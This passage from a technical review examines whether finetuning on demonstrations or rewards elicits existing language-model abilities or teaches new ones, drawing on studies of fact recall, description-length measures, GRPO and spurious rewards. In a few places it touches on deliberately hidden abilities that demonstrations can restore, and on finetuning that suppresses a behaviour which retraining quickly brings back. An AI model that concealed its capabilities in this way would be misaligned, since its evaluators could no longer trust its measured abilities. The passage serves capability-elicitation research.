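They leave open whether finetuning elicits an ability the model already has or teaches it one that further pretraining would have produced later. Some of the gain may be neither, since always giving the most common answer from the training data scores 2.6% on the school mathematics test. Still, chance performance from prompts does not show that the model is far from having the ability.

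### GPT-3.5 and chess

In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. One user estimated that it played chess at about the level of a good club player. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, notes that until then, machine-learning models were good at chess only if they were explicitly designed to play games. OpenAI's chat models of the time played badly, often because they attempted illegal moves.

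A group of researchers then finetuned the chat version of GPT-3.5 to play chess. Some prompts gave the game so far as a single block of standard notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nc3", while others split the same moves into alternating chat messages. Before finetuning, even the prompts that reliably produced replies in the form of a chess move led to illegal moves between 5% and just over 25% of the time. Finetuning removed most of the differences between the single-block prompts, but the models finetuned on alternating messages still made clearly more illegal moves than those finetuned on single blocks. None of the finetuned models was as reliable as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which made illegal moves at most 0.25% of the time.

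One explanation is that the skill was tied to the notation the model had seen in pretraining. Willison (2024) cites an OpenAI paper reporting that GPT-4's pretraining data included games recorded as a single sequence of moves, all by players rated at least 1800. GPT-3.5 may well have had similar data. Willison also describes chess experiments in which performance improved greatly when the prompt contained three worked examples. Having the model repeat all the previous moves before choosing its own also helped. Repeating the moves puts the game back into a familiar form, much as reciting a biography would bring back the cues for recalling the person's employer.

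Chat training may also have damaged the skill. This would explain why even the single-block format did not bring illegal moves down to the level of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. But it cannot have erased the skill, because with the best prompts the chat model's moves were about as good. Critics of the experiment suggested that the finetuning may have been too weak. OpenAI did not disclose how its finetuning service worked, and a light method such as LoRA with limited data might leave a gap that more thorough training would close.

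These explanations are compatible, since weak finetuning might be enough when the format is familiar but not when the model must also learn to connect a new format to its skill. The experiment is good evidence that format affects how much finetuning is needed, but it does not show that the alternating format made good play impossible.

### Stored facts that newer models fail to recall

The gap between storing something and being able to use it persists in models much stronger than GPT-3.5. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered each of four separate questions about it. Two questions followed the direction of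 the original text ("Where did the band Oasis play its first gig?") and two reversed it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% when they didn't reason first. The definitions make some gap likely, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only if the model succeeds on all four questions. But the direction of the question also mattered. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When Calderon and colleagues offered the answers as multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. So the models could recognise a connection that they often could not use to produce an answer.

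Probes give similar evidence from inside the network. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models roughly 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. Measured this way, knowledge was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, when the scores came from a probe of the model's internal values than when they came from its output probabilities. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

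On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Sampling can therefore miss information in the weights, which is a problem for any definition of ability based on what a model produces in a realistic number of attempts. The result does not prove that the model could have been made to produce all of these answers, since judging an answer is easier than finding it.

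### Recovering facts by reasoning first

Many newer models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This can help them recall facts, even when a question involves nothing to work out, such as where a band first played. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models trained to reason had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps models recall what they have already stored.

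Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Thinking to Recall*, using models whose reasoning they could switch on or off. They found two causes, one of which is extra computation. When they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Writing the sentence once helped less. But very long filler made the results worse, and filler never fully matched real reasoning.

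The other cause is that related facts help the model recall the answer. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered wrongly without reasoning but correctly after listing the kings. To separate the effect of the facts from that of the act of reasoning, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that revealed the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

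The model may invent the facts it uses. Across one set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Differences in question difficulty probably explain much of this gap, because it was considerably smaller when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

Models do not always reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models recalled facts better when told to think step by step, an instruction they do not need for mathematics or coding. Rewarding correct answers during training improved their recall further.

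Reward training can also help models that answer directly. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three models for correct answers given without reasoning, then tested them on facts that did not appear in the training questions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one set of questions rose from 30% to 46%, while finetuning on demonstrations left it at 29%. On a much harder set, where all three models began at around 5% or below, reward training brought no meaningful gain. The successes contrast with the biography experiments, where finetuning on one group of people barely improved answers about the others. A likely reason is that web text mentions many facts in several ways, so pretraining had already made them easier to retrieve.

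### Scale, variety and format

How much a model can store depends on its size. A later paper in Allen-Zhu and Li's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), estimates from controlled experiments that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more factual knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined, but a model also has to use its capacity for other things.

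Increasing a model's size helps it recall facts less than it helps it encode them. In the Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts the model had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share it had encoded but could not recall without reasoning grew to as much as 40%. Some of this growth is expected, because a model can only fail to recall facts that it has encoded. Still, a larger model may have more knowledge left to elicit.

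Varied pretraining text makes stored facts easier to elicit, even facts that are worded only one way. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the pretraining data, each with five reworded and reordered biographies, and finetuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect, so the variety has to come from similar text.

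Commercial models show signs of the same thing, though the evidence is indirect. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% from the least visited pages and 84.6% from the most visited. Visits to a page are only a rough guide to how often, and in how many ways, the pretraining text mentioned its subject.

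The format of a question matters because a model may store the same fact separately for different formats. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested this on OLMo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from throughout its training. Let E(f, t) be the point in training at which the model first reliably retrieves fact f in format t, such as an open question or multiple choice. If all formats drew on one shared store, then

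E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, any other format), E(format t))

where E(format t) is the point at which the model becomes competent at the format in general. In other words, once the model can retrieve a fact in one format and can handle another, it should be able to retrieve the fact in both. In about half of the cases they could test, this did not happen on time. Facts that the model could produce in an open question or by filling in a blank usually carried over to other formats better than facts it could only pick out in multiple choice.

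Elhelo and colleagues also searched other models for small groups of network components that mattered for one fact in one format. In one experiment, switching off such a group cut accuracy on its own format by 29–89%, but changed the results for the same fact in other formats by no more than 8%. The search selected for groups with this property, and a group might retrieve a fact rather than store it. Either way, a test in one format can miss facts that the model would produce in another.

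When the model reasons before answering, it seems to use several of these routes. In another of their experiments, switching off the components for the format in use lowered accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12–30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the components for a different format had little effect when the model answered directly, but lowered accuracy by 11–31% when it reasoned first.

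## How finetuning on demonstrations elicits or teaches

Finetuning on demonstrations can elicit an ability or teach one. Accuracy gains may not show which has happened, so Donoway and colleagues measure how much information the model takes from the data.

### Counting the bits a model absorbs

Their measure, excess description length (EDL), treats prediction as compression. Call the correct output for an example its label. If a model gives the label probability p, its loss is −log₂ p bits, which is also the length of the label in an ideal code built from the model's predictions. A label with a probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits, and a label with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit. EDL for n training examples takes five steps:

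1. Record the pretrained model's loss on the first label, before training on it. Call the pretrained weights θ₀.
2. Train on that example, which gives new weights θ₁, and record the updated model's loss on the second label.
3. Continue through all n examples and add up the losses. The total is the minimum description length: MDL = Σ_{i=1}^{n} −log₂ p(y_i | x_i, θ_{i−1}), where x_i is an input and y_i its label.
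4. Finish training, with further passes through the data if they help, and measure the final model's average loss, L_test, on new examples of the same kind.
5. Subtract what the final model would need for n new labels: EDL = MDL − n × L_test.

Donoway and colleagues explain the subtraction with two people, Alice and Bob, who hold identical copies of the pretrained model. Alice has the inputs and the labels, while Bob has only the inputs. Alice sends each label in a code based on the current model, and both then train their copies on it in the same way. At the end Bob has the finetuned model, although Alice has sent no weights. The MDL is the total number of bits Alice sent. Encoding n new labels with the final model would still take n × L_test bits. Subtracting this amount from the MDL removes the detail that training did not make predictable and leaves the part that improved the model's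 predictions.

Suppose two models train on the same 100 examples. Both start with a loss of 2 bits per label, which corresponds to a 25% probability for the right answer, and finish at 0.5 bits, or about 71%. The first model's loss drops to 0.5 bits after one example, so encoding all 100 labels during training takes 2 + 99 × 0.5 = 51.5 bits. Encoding 100 new labels with the final model would take 50 bits, and EDL is the difference, 1.5 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 100 examples, averaging about 1.25 bits per label. Encoding its labels takes about 125 bits in total, so its EDL is about 75 bits. The two models would have matching test scores both before and after training, even though the second absorbed about 50 times as much information.

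EDL depends on the training procedure as well as the model. Suppose the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, is so low that the loss hardly changes during the first pass through the data and reaches 0.5 only after many more. Encoding each label then takes nearly 2 bits, and EDL approaches 150 bits even if the model already had the ability. A badly tuned run can therefore make elicitation look like teaching, and comparisons between models are fair only if they use the same procedure.

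EDL is never negative on average if no update raises the expected loss on new data. The final model then predicts at least as well as every earlier version, so no label contributes a negative amount on average. Low learning rates and stopping before the model overfits help to satisfy this assumption, but high learning rates or very long training on little data can violate it. A clearly negative EDL is a sign that finetuning made the model worse at new cases, though a slightly negative one may only be noise from a small test set.

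### Random labels, rare inputs and formats

In one of the simple cases that Donoway and colleagues work through, a coin flip decides each label. Encoding each label with a sensible model takes 1 bit during the first pass, and encoding each new label afterwards still takes 1 bit. EDL is therefore zero, even if the model goes on to memorise every training label. Researchers can use this as a check, because shuffling the labels of a real dataset should make its EDL fall sharply.

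Rules that apply to few inputs add little to EDL. If a rule saves 4 bits per label on 1% of inputs, learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.04 bits. A dangerous ability that matters for only a handful of requests could therefore add almost nothing to an EDL calculated over a broad range of requests. Somebody worried about that ability would need to measure EDL on the requests where it matters.

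The format of the demonstrations can make teaching look like elicitation. If every demonstration begins with "The answer is", the model soon learns to predict those words. EDL per example can then fall at first, as it does in elicitation, before the model starts to learn the task itself. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens of the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

The way EDL per example changes with the size of the dataset also helps to separate elicitation from teaching. The model that needed one example would still absorb 1.5 bits from 1,000 examples, so its EDL per example would fall from 0.015 to 0.0015. Now suppose that a task has K equally common concepts, and that one example of a concept lowers the loss on it by Δ bits. Then, approximately,

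EDL/n = (KΔ/n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

This quantity rises at first, peaks at about n = 1.79K and then falls. With 100 concepts, the peak comes at about 179 examples, when the model has seen roughly 83 of the concepts. When n is small, most labels have a high loss, but the final model would also have a high loss on most new labels, so little of the loss counts as absorbed.

A single example is sometimes enough to identify the task. If a model has eight equally likely readings of a task and only one of them gives the demonstrated output, that output provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information and leaves one reading. A yes-or-no label can resolve at most one bit of uncertainty about the rule on average, although Donoway and colleagues suggest it can resolve many. But demonstrations for language models are usually sentences or whole solutions, which can carry many bits.

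### Experiments with few bits

*Bits That Count* (2026) applied EDL to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When models already had the ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to reach a large fraction of their best performance. Teaching models an ability they lacked took orders of magnitude more information to reach comparable performance.

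The argument could become circular if a low EDL is simply treated as the definition of elicitation. Donoway and colleagues preview an experiment that avoids this by giving models the missing skill in advance. For example, they taught models multiplication written with an operator sign before finetuning them on a task that needed it. This changed the EDL pattern from one of teaching to one of elicitation, and cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the experimenters controlled which models had the skill, this is stronger evidence than a comparison between tasks that merely seem familiar or unfamiliar.

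EDL also helps predict when LoRA, which trains a small correction to the weights, will do worse than full finetuning. According to the same preview, performance degrades in teaching once the model has to absorb more than about 1 bit per trainable parameter, and in elicitation at only 0.01 to 0.1 bits. The limit for teaching is close to the 2 bits per parameter that *Physics of Language Models* gives for stored facts, so the correction may be too small to store what the model has to learn. A lack of capacity cannot explain the much lower limit for elicitation, and Donoway and colleagues leave its cause open.

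### Experiments with few parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) counts trained parameters instead of bits. It trains only a random selection of a model's parameters and measures how much this closes the gap between the pretrained model and a fully finetuned one. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. An S-shaped logistic curve described the relationship across tasks, model sizes and model families. The parameter counts are upper bounds, because a better selection might close as much of the gap with fewer parameters.

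*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method that finds the directions in which each weight matrix already transforms its input most strongly, then trains a few numbers that recombine them. Many layers can share the same numbers, so training 13 of them can change weights throughout the network.

They tested TinyLoRA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

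| Trained numbers | Finetuned on demonstrations | Finetuned on rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 83% | 91% |
| 120 | 84% | 95% |

Training on demonstrations required updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reward training did to reach the same results. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because a written solution contains many choices of wording that don't affect whether it is correct. Training on demonstrations pushes the model to reproduce all of these choices, and an update of only 13 parameters has little room for them. A reward for the right answer carries less information, but nearly all of it concerns the task. When finetuning a few parameters on demonstrations achieves little, the ability may therefore still be easy to elicit.

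Much of the initial gain on GSM8K could come from adapting to the prompt or the answer format rather than from better mathematics. Before finetuning, the model scored 76% in Morris and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, but 88% on the same benchmark in the evaluation from another study that they used for their harder tests. Format is less likely to explain the whole gain on those harder tests, where reward training of 13 parameters raised the average over six sets of problems from 40% to 50%, and full finetuning raised it to 55%.

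The number of parameters that need training also depends on the model family. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Meta's Llama models to reach the same performance, and Llama barely improved when fewer than five were trained. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, the success of such small updates partly reflects how easily training can bring back familiar material, rather than how easily it can bring out reasoning in general. The experiments also covered only mathematics.

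### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that finetuning mostly elicits what a model can already do predates these measurements. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*: a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use when responding to people. Alignment here means turning a model that continues text into a helpful assistant.

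To test the hypothesis, they finetuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples. They took 750 from sources such as question-and-answer sites and wrote most of the rest. Human judges then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. The judges rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and in 65% at least as good as that of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same LLaMA model finetuned on 52,000 examples.

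In further tests on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers improved the results, but more examples of the same kind did not. This fits the hypothesis, since a model needs few examples to learn a style. But judges who choose the better of two answers may reward style as well as substance.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed that preference judgments can favour a less accurate model. They finetuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The mathematics copy solved 46.5% of the test problems, against 14.7% for the LIMA copy. But GPT-4o, judging the answers with the comparison prompt from *LIMA*, preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time.

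Raghavendra and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort the models' mistakes. About 100 examples eliminated most of the style and format errors that finetuning could fix, but reasoning errors kept falling as the dataset grew. Accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples. They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. However, we would also expect steady improvement if the model had the necessary skills but needed many examples to apply them reliably, a possibility they acknowledge.

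The dispute partly turns on what "knowledge" and "capabilities" mean. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with the length of a computer program. Let T be a task, δ a target score and θ the weights of a pretrained model. The complexity of the task given the model is

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

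Without the model, the complexity is C(T_δ). Under the hypothesis, C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small for many useful tasks. The program can contain a prompt, a set of demonstrations with code to train on them, or finished LoRA weights, which makes these three ways of adapting a model comparable. The program encodes prompts and demonstrations using the model's predictions, much as Alice does.

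The programs were short. Without adaptation, none of the three pretrained models scored above 30% on GSM8K, but a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. A program of similar length raised Olmo3-7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Following detailed instructions required longer programs, slightly over 10 million bits for the best scores. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training on demonstrations among those of medium length, and LoRA weights among the longest.

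Under this definition, whether finetuning counts as superficial depends on the target score, so *LIMA* and its critics could both be right. A program of a few hundred bytes can achieve most of the performance, while the last few points may require a far longer one. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes, and much longer programs barely improved on that.

Whether reasoning appears superficial also depends on how we adapt the model. Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that reasoning is not superficial because retraining only a model's output layer did not achieve good scores on GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this is an inefficient way to adapt a model, since other programs were shorter and more accurate. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) attributes much of the difference between pretrained models and assistants to a narrow set of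 stylistic tokens, but suggests that reasoning may be less superficial.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, the finetuning that developers do before release. The pretrained version of the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 needed a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of a full copy of its weights, to reach its best GSM8K score of 58.4%. The post-trained version reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved its score. This suggests that post-training greatly shortens the program needed for strong performance. The post-training data included GSM8K training problems, which could explain part of the effect.

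### What changes inside the network

If finetuning mostly redirects existing abilities, the old computations should remain afterwards. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk et al., 2023) looked for them in small transformers trained on artificial strings. During pretraining, the models learned to count how often certain letters occurred. The researchers then finetuned them to count only the letter b, using strings in which b often occurred exactly once more than a. A model could therefore often get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

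Models that had almost never counted b in pretraining learned this shortcut, so they did well when the relationship between a and b held and badly when it didn't. After finetuning with a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons made such a model count a again and lowered its performance on b. Probes could still read the number of a's from the model's internal values. Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper, because it changes the result of an old computation without replacing it. Models that had plenty of practice counting b in pretraining learned to count it properly unless the shortcut fitted every finetuning example.

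When retrained to count *a*, finetuned models that had lost this ability recovered it within about 3,000 steps, and often much sooner. Models that had learned to count *b* but never *a* needed at least 4,500 steps. In these experiments, finetuning hid the ability more than it removed it.

Jain and colleagues found something similar in models that write simple children's stories. They finetuned the models to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. After one finetuning method, 12% of a model's stories contained twists, the same share as for a control model whose pretraining data had none. Thirty steps of retraining raised this to 56% for the finetuned model and 31% for the control, and 300 steps raised it to 69% and 44%. A model trained to stop a behaviour can therefore be much quicker to retrain than a model that never learned it.

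These results come from small models, and finetuning with a higher learning rate changed the original computation more. The evidence on larger models is mixed. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises earlier work in which finetuning made models attend more to instructions, mainly changed stylistic tokens and did not change where facts were stored. One of the studies it cites found that the final layers contribute most to instruction following. These findings are consistent with finetuning making a small addition to existing circuits.

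*Represented but misread* (2026) finds that post-training left the models' representation of a text largely as it was, in line with the superficial alignment hypothesis, but changed how they used it to answer a question. The change involved weights in the early layers and affected the quality of the models' judgements, not only their format. In some models, including Gemma 3, less of the relevant information was available at the point where the model had to answer. So finetuning can also make it harder for a model to use information it represents.

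### Do few bits prove that an ability was already there?

Morris and colleagues trained 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each. English, arithmetic and a method for solving word problems could not fit into 26 bytes, so there is a fairly strong argument that nearly all of that came from the pretrained weights.

The argument works only if the behaviour would need many bits without the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the information that a model holds about a task as

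I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

A program that answers "yes" to everything is very short with or without a pretrained model, so eliciting this behaviour easily is no evidence of what the model learned in pretraining. Predicting coin flips is also simple, which helps explain how a soft prefix could make even an untrained transformer do it well.

Nobody can calculate C(T_δ) exactly, and useful estimates are hard to get for complex tasks. A practical substitute is to adapt an untrained network in the same way and measure its score. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues did this with Olmo3-7B, the untrained version reached at most 1.1% on GSM8K, while the pretrained one reached 67.6%. On the instruction-following test, they reached 26.6% and 68.5%. A small update that raised a model's score to 25% would therefore be good evidence of an existing ability on GSM8K, but poor evidence on the instruction-following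 test.

A small update that produces a behaviour may show only that the model already had the component skills. Morris and colleagues suggest that their 13-parameter update may work partly by making the model write longer solutions, which is known to improve mathematical reasoning. The model could already do each step, but it may rarely have combined enough of them. Li and Liu might call this creation rather than elicitation, but for judging the risk of releasing a model's weights, how little finetuning the behaviour requires matters more than which term applies.

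The opposite inference, that a model lacks an ability because producing the behaviour takes many bits, is much weaker. Any program researchers find gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one, and the result of any finetuning run depends on its data, its learning rate and the parameters it trains. The models that could recite biographies but not answer questions about them show that information can be in the weights while ordinary finetuning fails to reach it. Greenblatt and colleagues can check for such failures directly because they hide the ability themselves and then count how many demonstrations restore it.

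## How finetuning on rewards depends on what the model already samples

Reward training scores only outputs that the model has produced, so the model must succeed occasionally before this training can make it succeed often. Demonstrations, by contrast, can contain outputs that the model would never have produced by itself.

Most research on this question uses mathematics and coding problems, because a program can check the answers. A common training algorithm is GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each problem, the model samples a group of answers, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer:

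A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ_r

Here r_i is the answer's reward, and r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If one of eight answers is right, its advantage is about 2.65, and each wrong answer gets about −0.38.

If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rewards for that problem then have no effect on the weights. The same happens if all eight are right.

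### The chance of sampling a success

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each sampled answer has a probability p of success, and p is 1 in 10,000, then 16,000 samples give about an 80% chance of at least one success. If p is 1 in a million, the same number gives only a 1.6% chance. Training runs sample far fewer answers to each problem at a time. In a group of 16, a model with p at 1 in 10,000 has a 0.16% chance of producing anything to reward. However, p can rise during training if practice on other problems improves the skills this one needs.

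Researchers measure the same thing across a test with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it for one problem, they sample n answers, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are right. The estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one of four answers is right, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5.

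### Why low pretraining loss does not guarantee coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study when pretraining gives good answers enough probability for sampling to find them. Let P(y | x) be the probability of response y to prompt x under a distribution that the model ought to cover, and let M(y | x) be the model's own probability. They define the coverage profile as

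Cov_N(P ‖ M) = Pr[ P(y | x) / M(y | x) ≥ N ]

for prompts x from the task and responses y from P. This is the fraction of responses, weighted by P, that the model makes at least N times too improbable, so a lower value means better coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the best, to succeed. They note that reward training probably needs some form of coverage too, but that this is less well understood.

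Pretraining loss is an imperfect guide to coverage because it averages over responses, and an average can hide a few very large errors. Suppose model A gives every good response half the probability it should have, so its KL divergence from P is 1 bit. Model B matches P exactly on 95% of prompts, but on the other 5% it gives good responses 1/65,536 of the probability they should have. Its divergence is 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 bits, so B has the lower loss. But at N = 1,000, Cov_N is 0 for A and 5% for B, and a thousand samples from B would rarely include a good response to a prompt in that 5%. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task, the divergence kept falling but coverage sometimes got worse.

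A low enough KL divergence guarantees good coverage, since Cov_N is at most KL/(ln N − 1), with KL in natural-log units. But the divergence over a whole response tends to grow with the response's length. If the divergence is 10 and N is 1,000, the bound is about 1.7, which is uninformative because Cov_N is a probability and can't exceed 1.

The main theorem avoids this problem. For a model that fits n training sequences as well as possible, it states that with high probability, up to constant factors,

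Cov_N ≤ C_fine / log N + C_coarse(N)

C_fine depends on how many different distributions the network could represent, measured at a fine resolution, and it shrinks as n grows. C_coarse measures the same thing at a much coarser resolution and accounts for rare responses that happen to be missing from the training data. Neither term depends explicitly on response length, so next-token prediction can achieve good coverage even while the divergence over whole responses is large. The theorem assumes that the network can represent the pretraining distribution, and it is useful for a task only if the pretraining data contain good responses to that task.

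### Base models given many attempts

If reward training can only strengthen what a model already samples, it may add no new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing pretrained models (base models) with versions trained on rewards, a method usually called reinforcement learning. They used Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and sampled up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

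In another experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| GRPO training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Both trends can occur together. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises this to 98% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. The average success rate for one attempt rises from 2% to 49%, but pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

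Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models solved. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The reward-trained model solved 19, all of which were among those 23. A model finetuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. They conclude that reward training makes existing solutions more frequent, while demonstrations from a stronger model can add new ones.

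Their detailed results vary more than this conclusion suggests. After short runs with six reward-training algorithms, three of the trained models matched or slightly exceeded the base model with 256 attempts per problem on the 821 test problems, and all six exceeded it on an easier test. Their trained coding model also solved at least one problem that its starting model did not. The evidence that reward training narrows what a model can solve is strongest for long training on a small set of problems.

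Pass@k can also overstate a model's ability because it counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning by hand on AIME problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Leaving out one ambiguous case, five of six had at least one valid solution. The coding results showed the same trend, and guessing is unlikely to explain them because a program has to pass every test.

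Failing all k attempts at a problem does not prove that a model lacks the ability to solve it. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail 256 attempts in a row about 8% of the time. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is of little practical use unless somebody can recognise the right answer, so making the model more reliable through training matters even if training adds no new solutions.

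### Gains from wrong and random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that a model can improve even when the rewards have nothing to do with the right answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which at first solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
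| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a random half of answers | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Much of the improvement came from the model's existing habit of writing Python code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training on any of the wrong or random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Simply making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. Llama models had no such useful habit. The same opening lowered their scores, and they gained little or nothing from random rewards.

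Random rewards can strengthen a habit because of a rule in GRPO called clipping, which limits how much training can change a token's probability before the model samples new answers. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to only 0.012, while one at 0.9 can never reach its limit, which would be 1.08. Clipping therefore tends to favour tokens that are already common. When Shao and colleagues turned it off, random rewards no longer produced a consistent gain, though individual runs still improved or worsened by chance.

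Contamination, where the pretraining data includes test questions, may explain part of the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also traces the gains to memorised answers, but it treats questions that the model gets right only after training as leaked, which partly assumes the conclusion. Results on newer questions are better evidence. On the 2024 AIME, wrong and random rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the model's training data ended, rewards that ignored the right answer changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewards that ignore the right answer can also help without contamination.

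Some of the apparent gain may come from low starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared pre-finetuning scores from several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised results and found discrepancies. *Spurious Rewards* itself reports that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could substantially improve the model's score before finetuning.

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they can only bring out what the model already had. Correct rewards may do more. Under correct rewards, the model's use of code rose at first and then fell as its reasoning in ordinary language improved, which suggests that it was learning something else. Shao and colleagues limit their claim about latent abilities to training on the scale of open-source projects.

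### Evidence that reward training can build new skills

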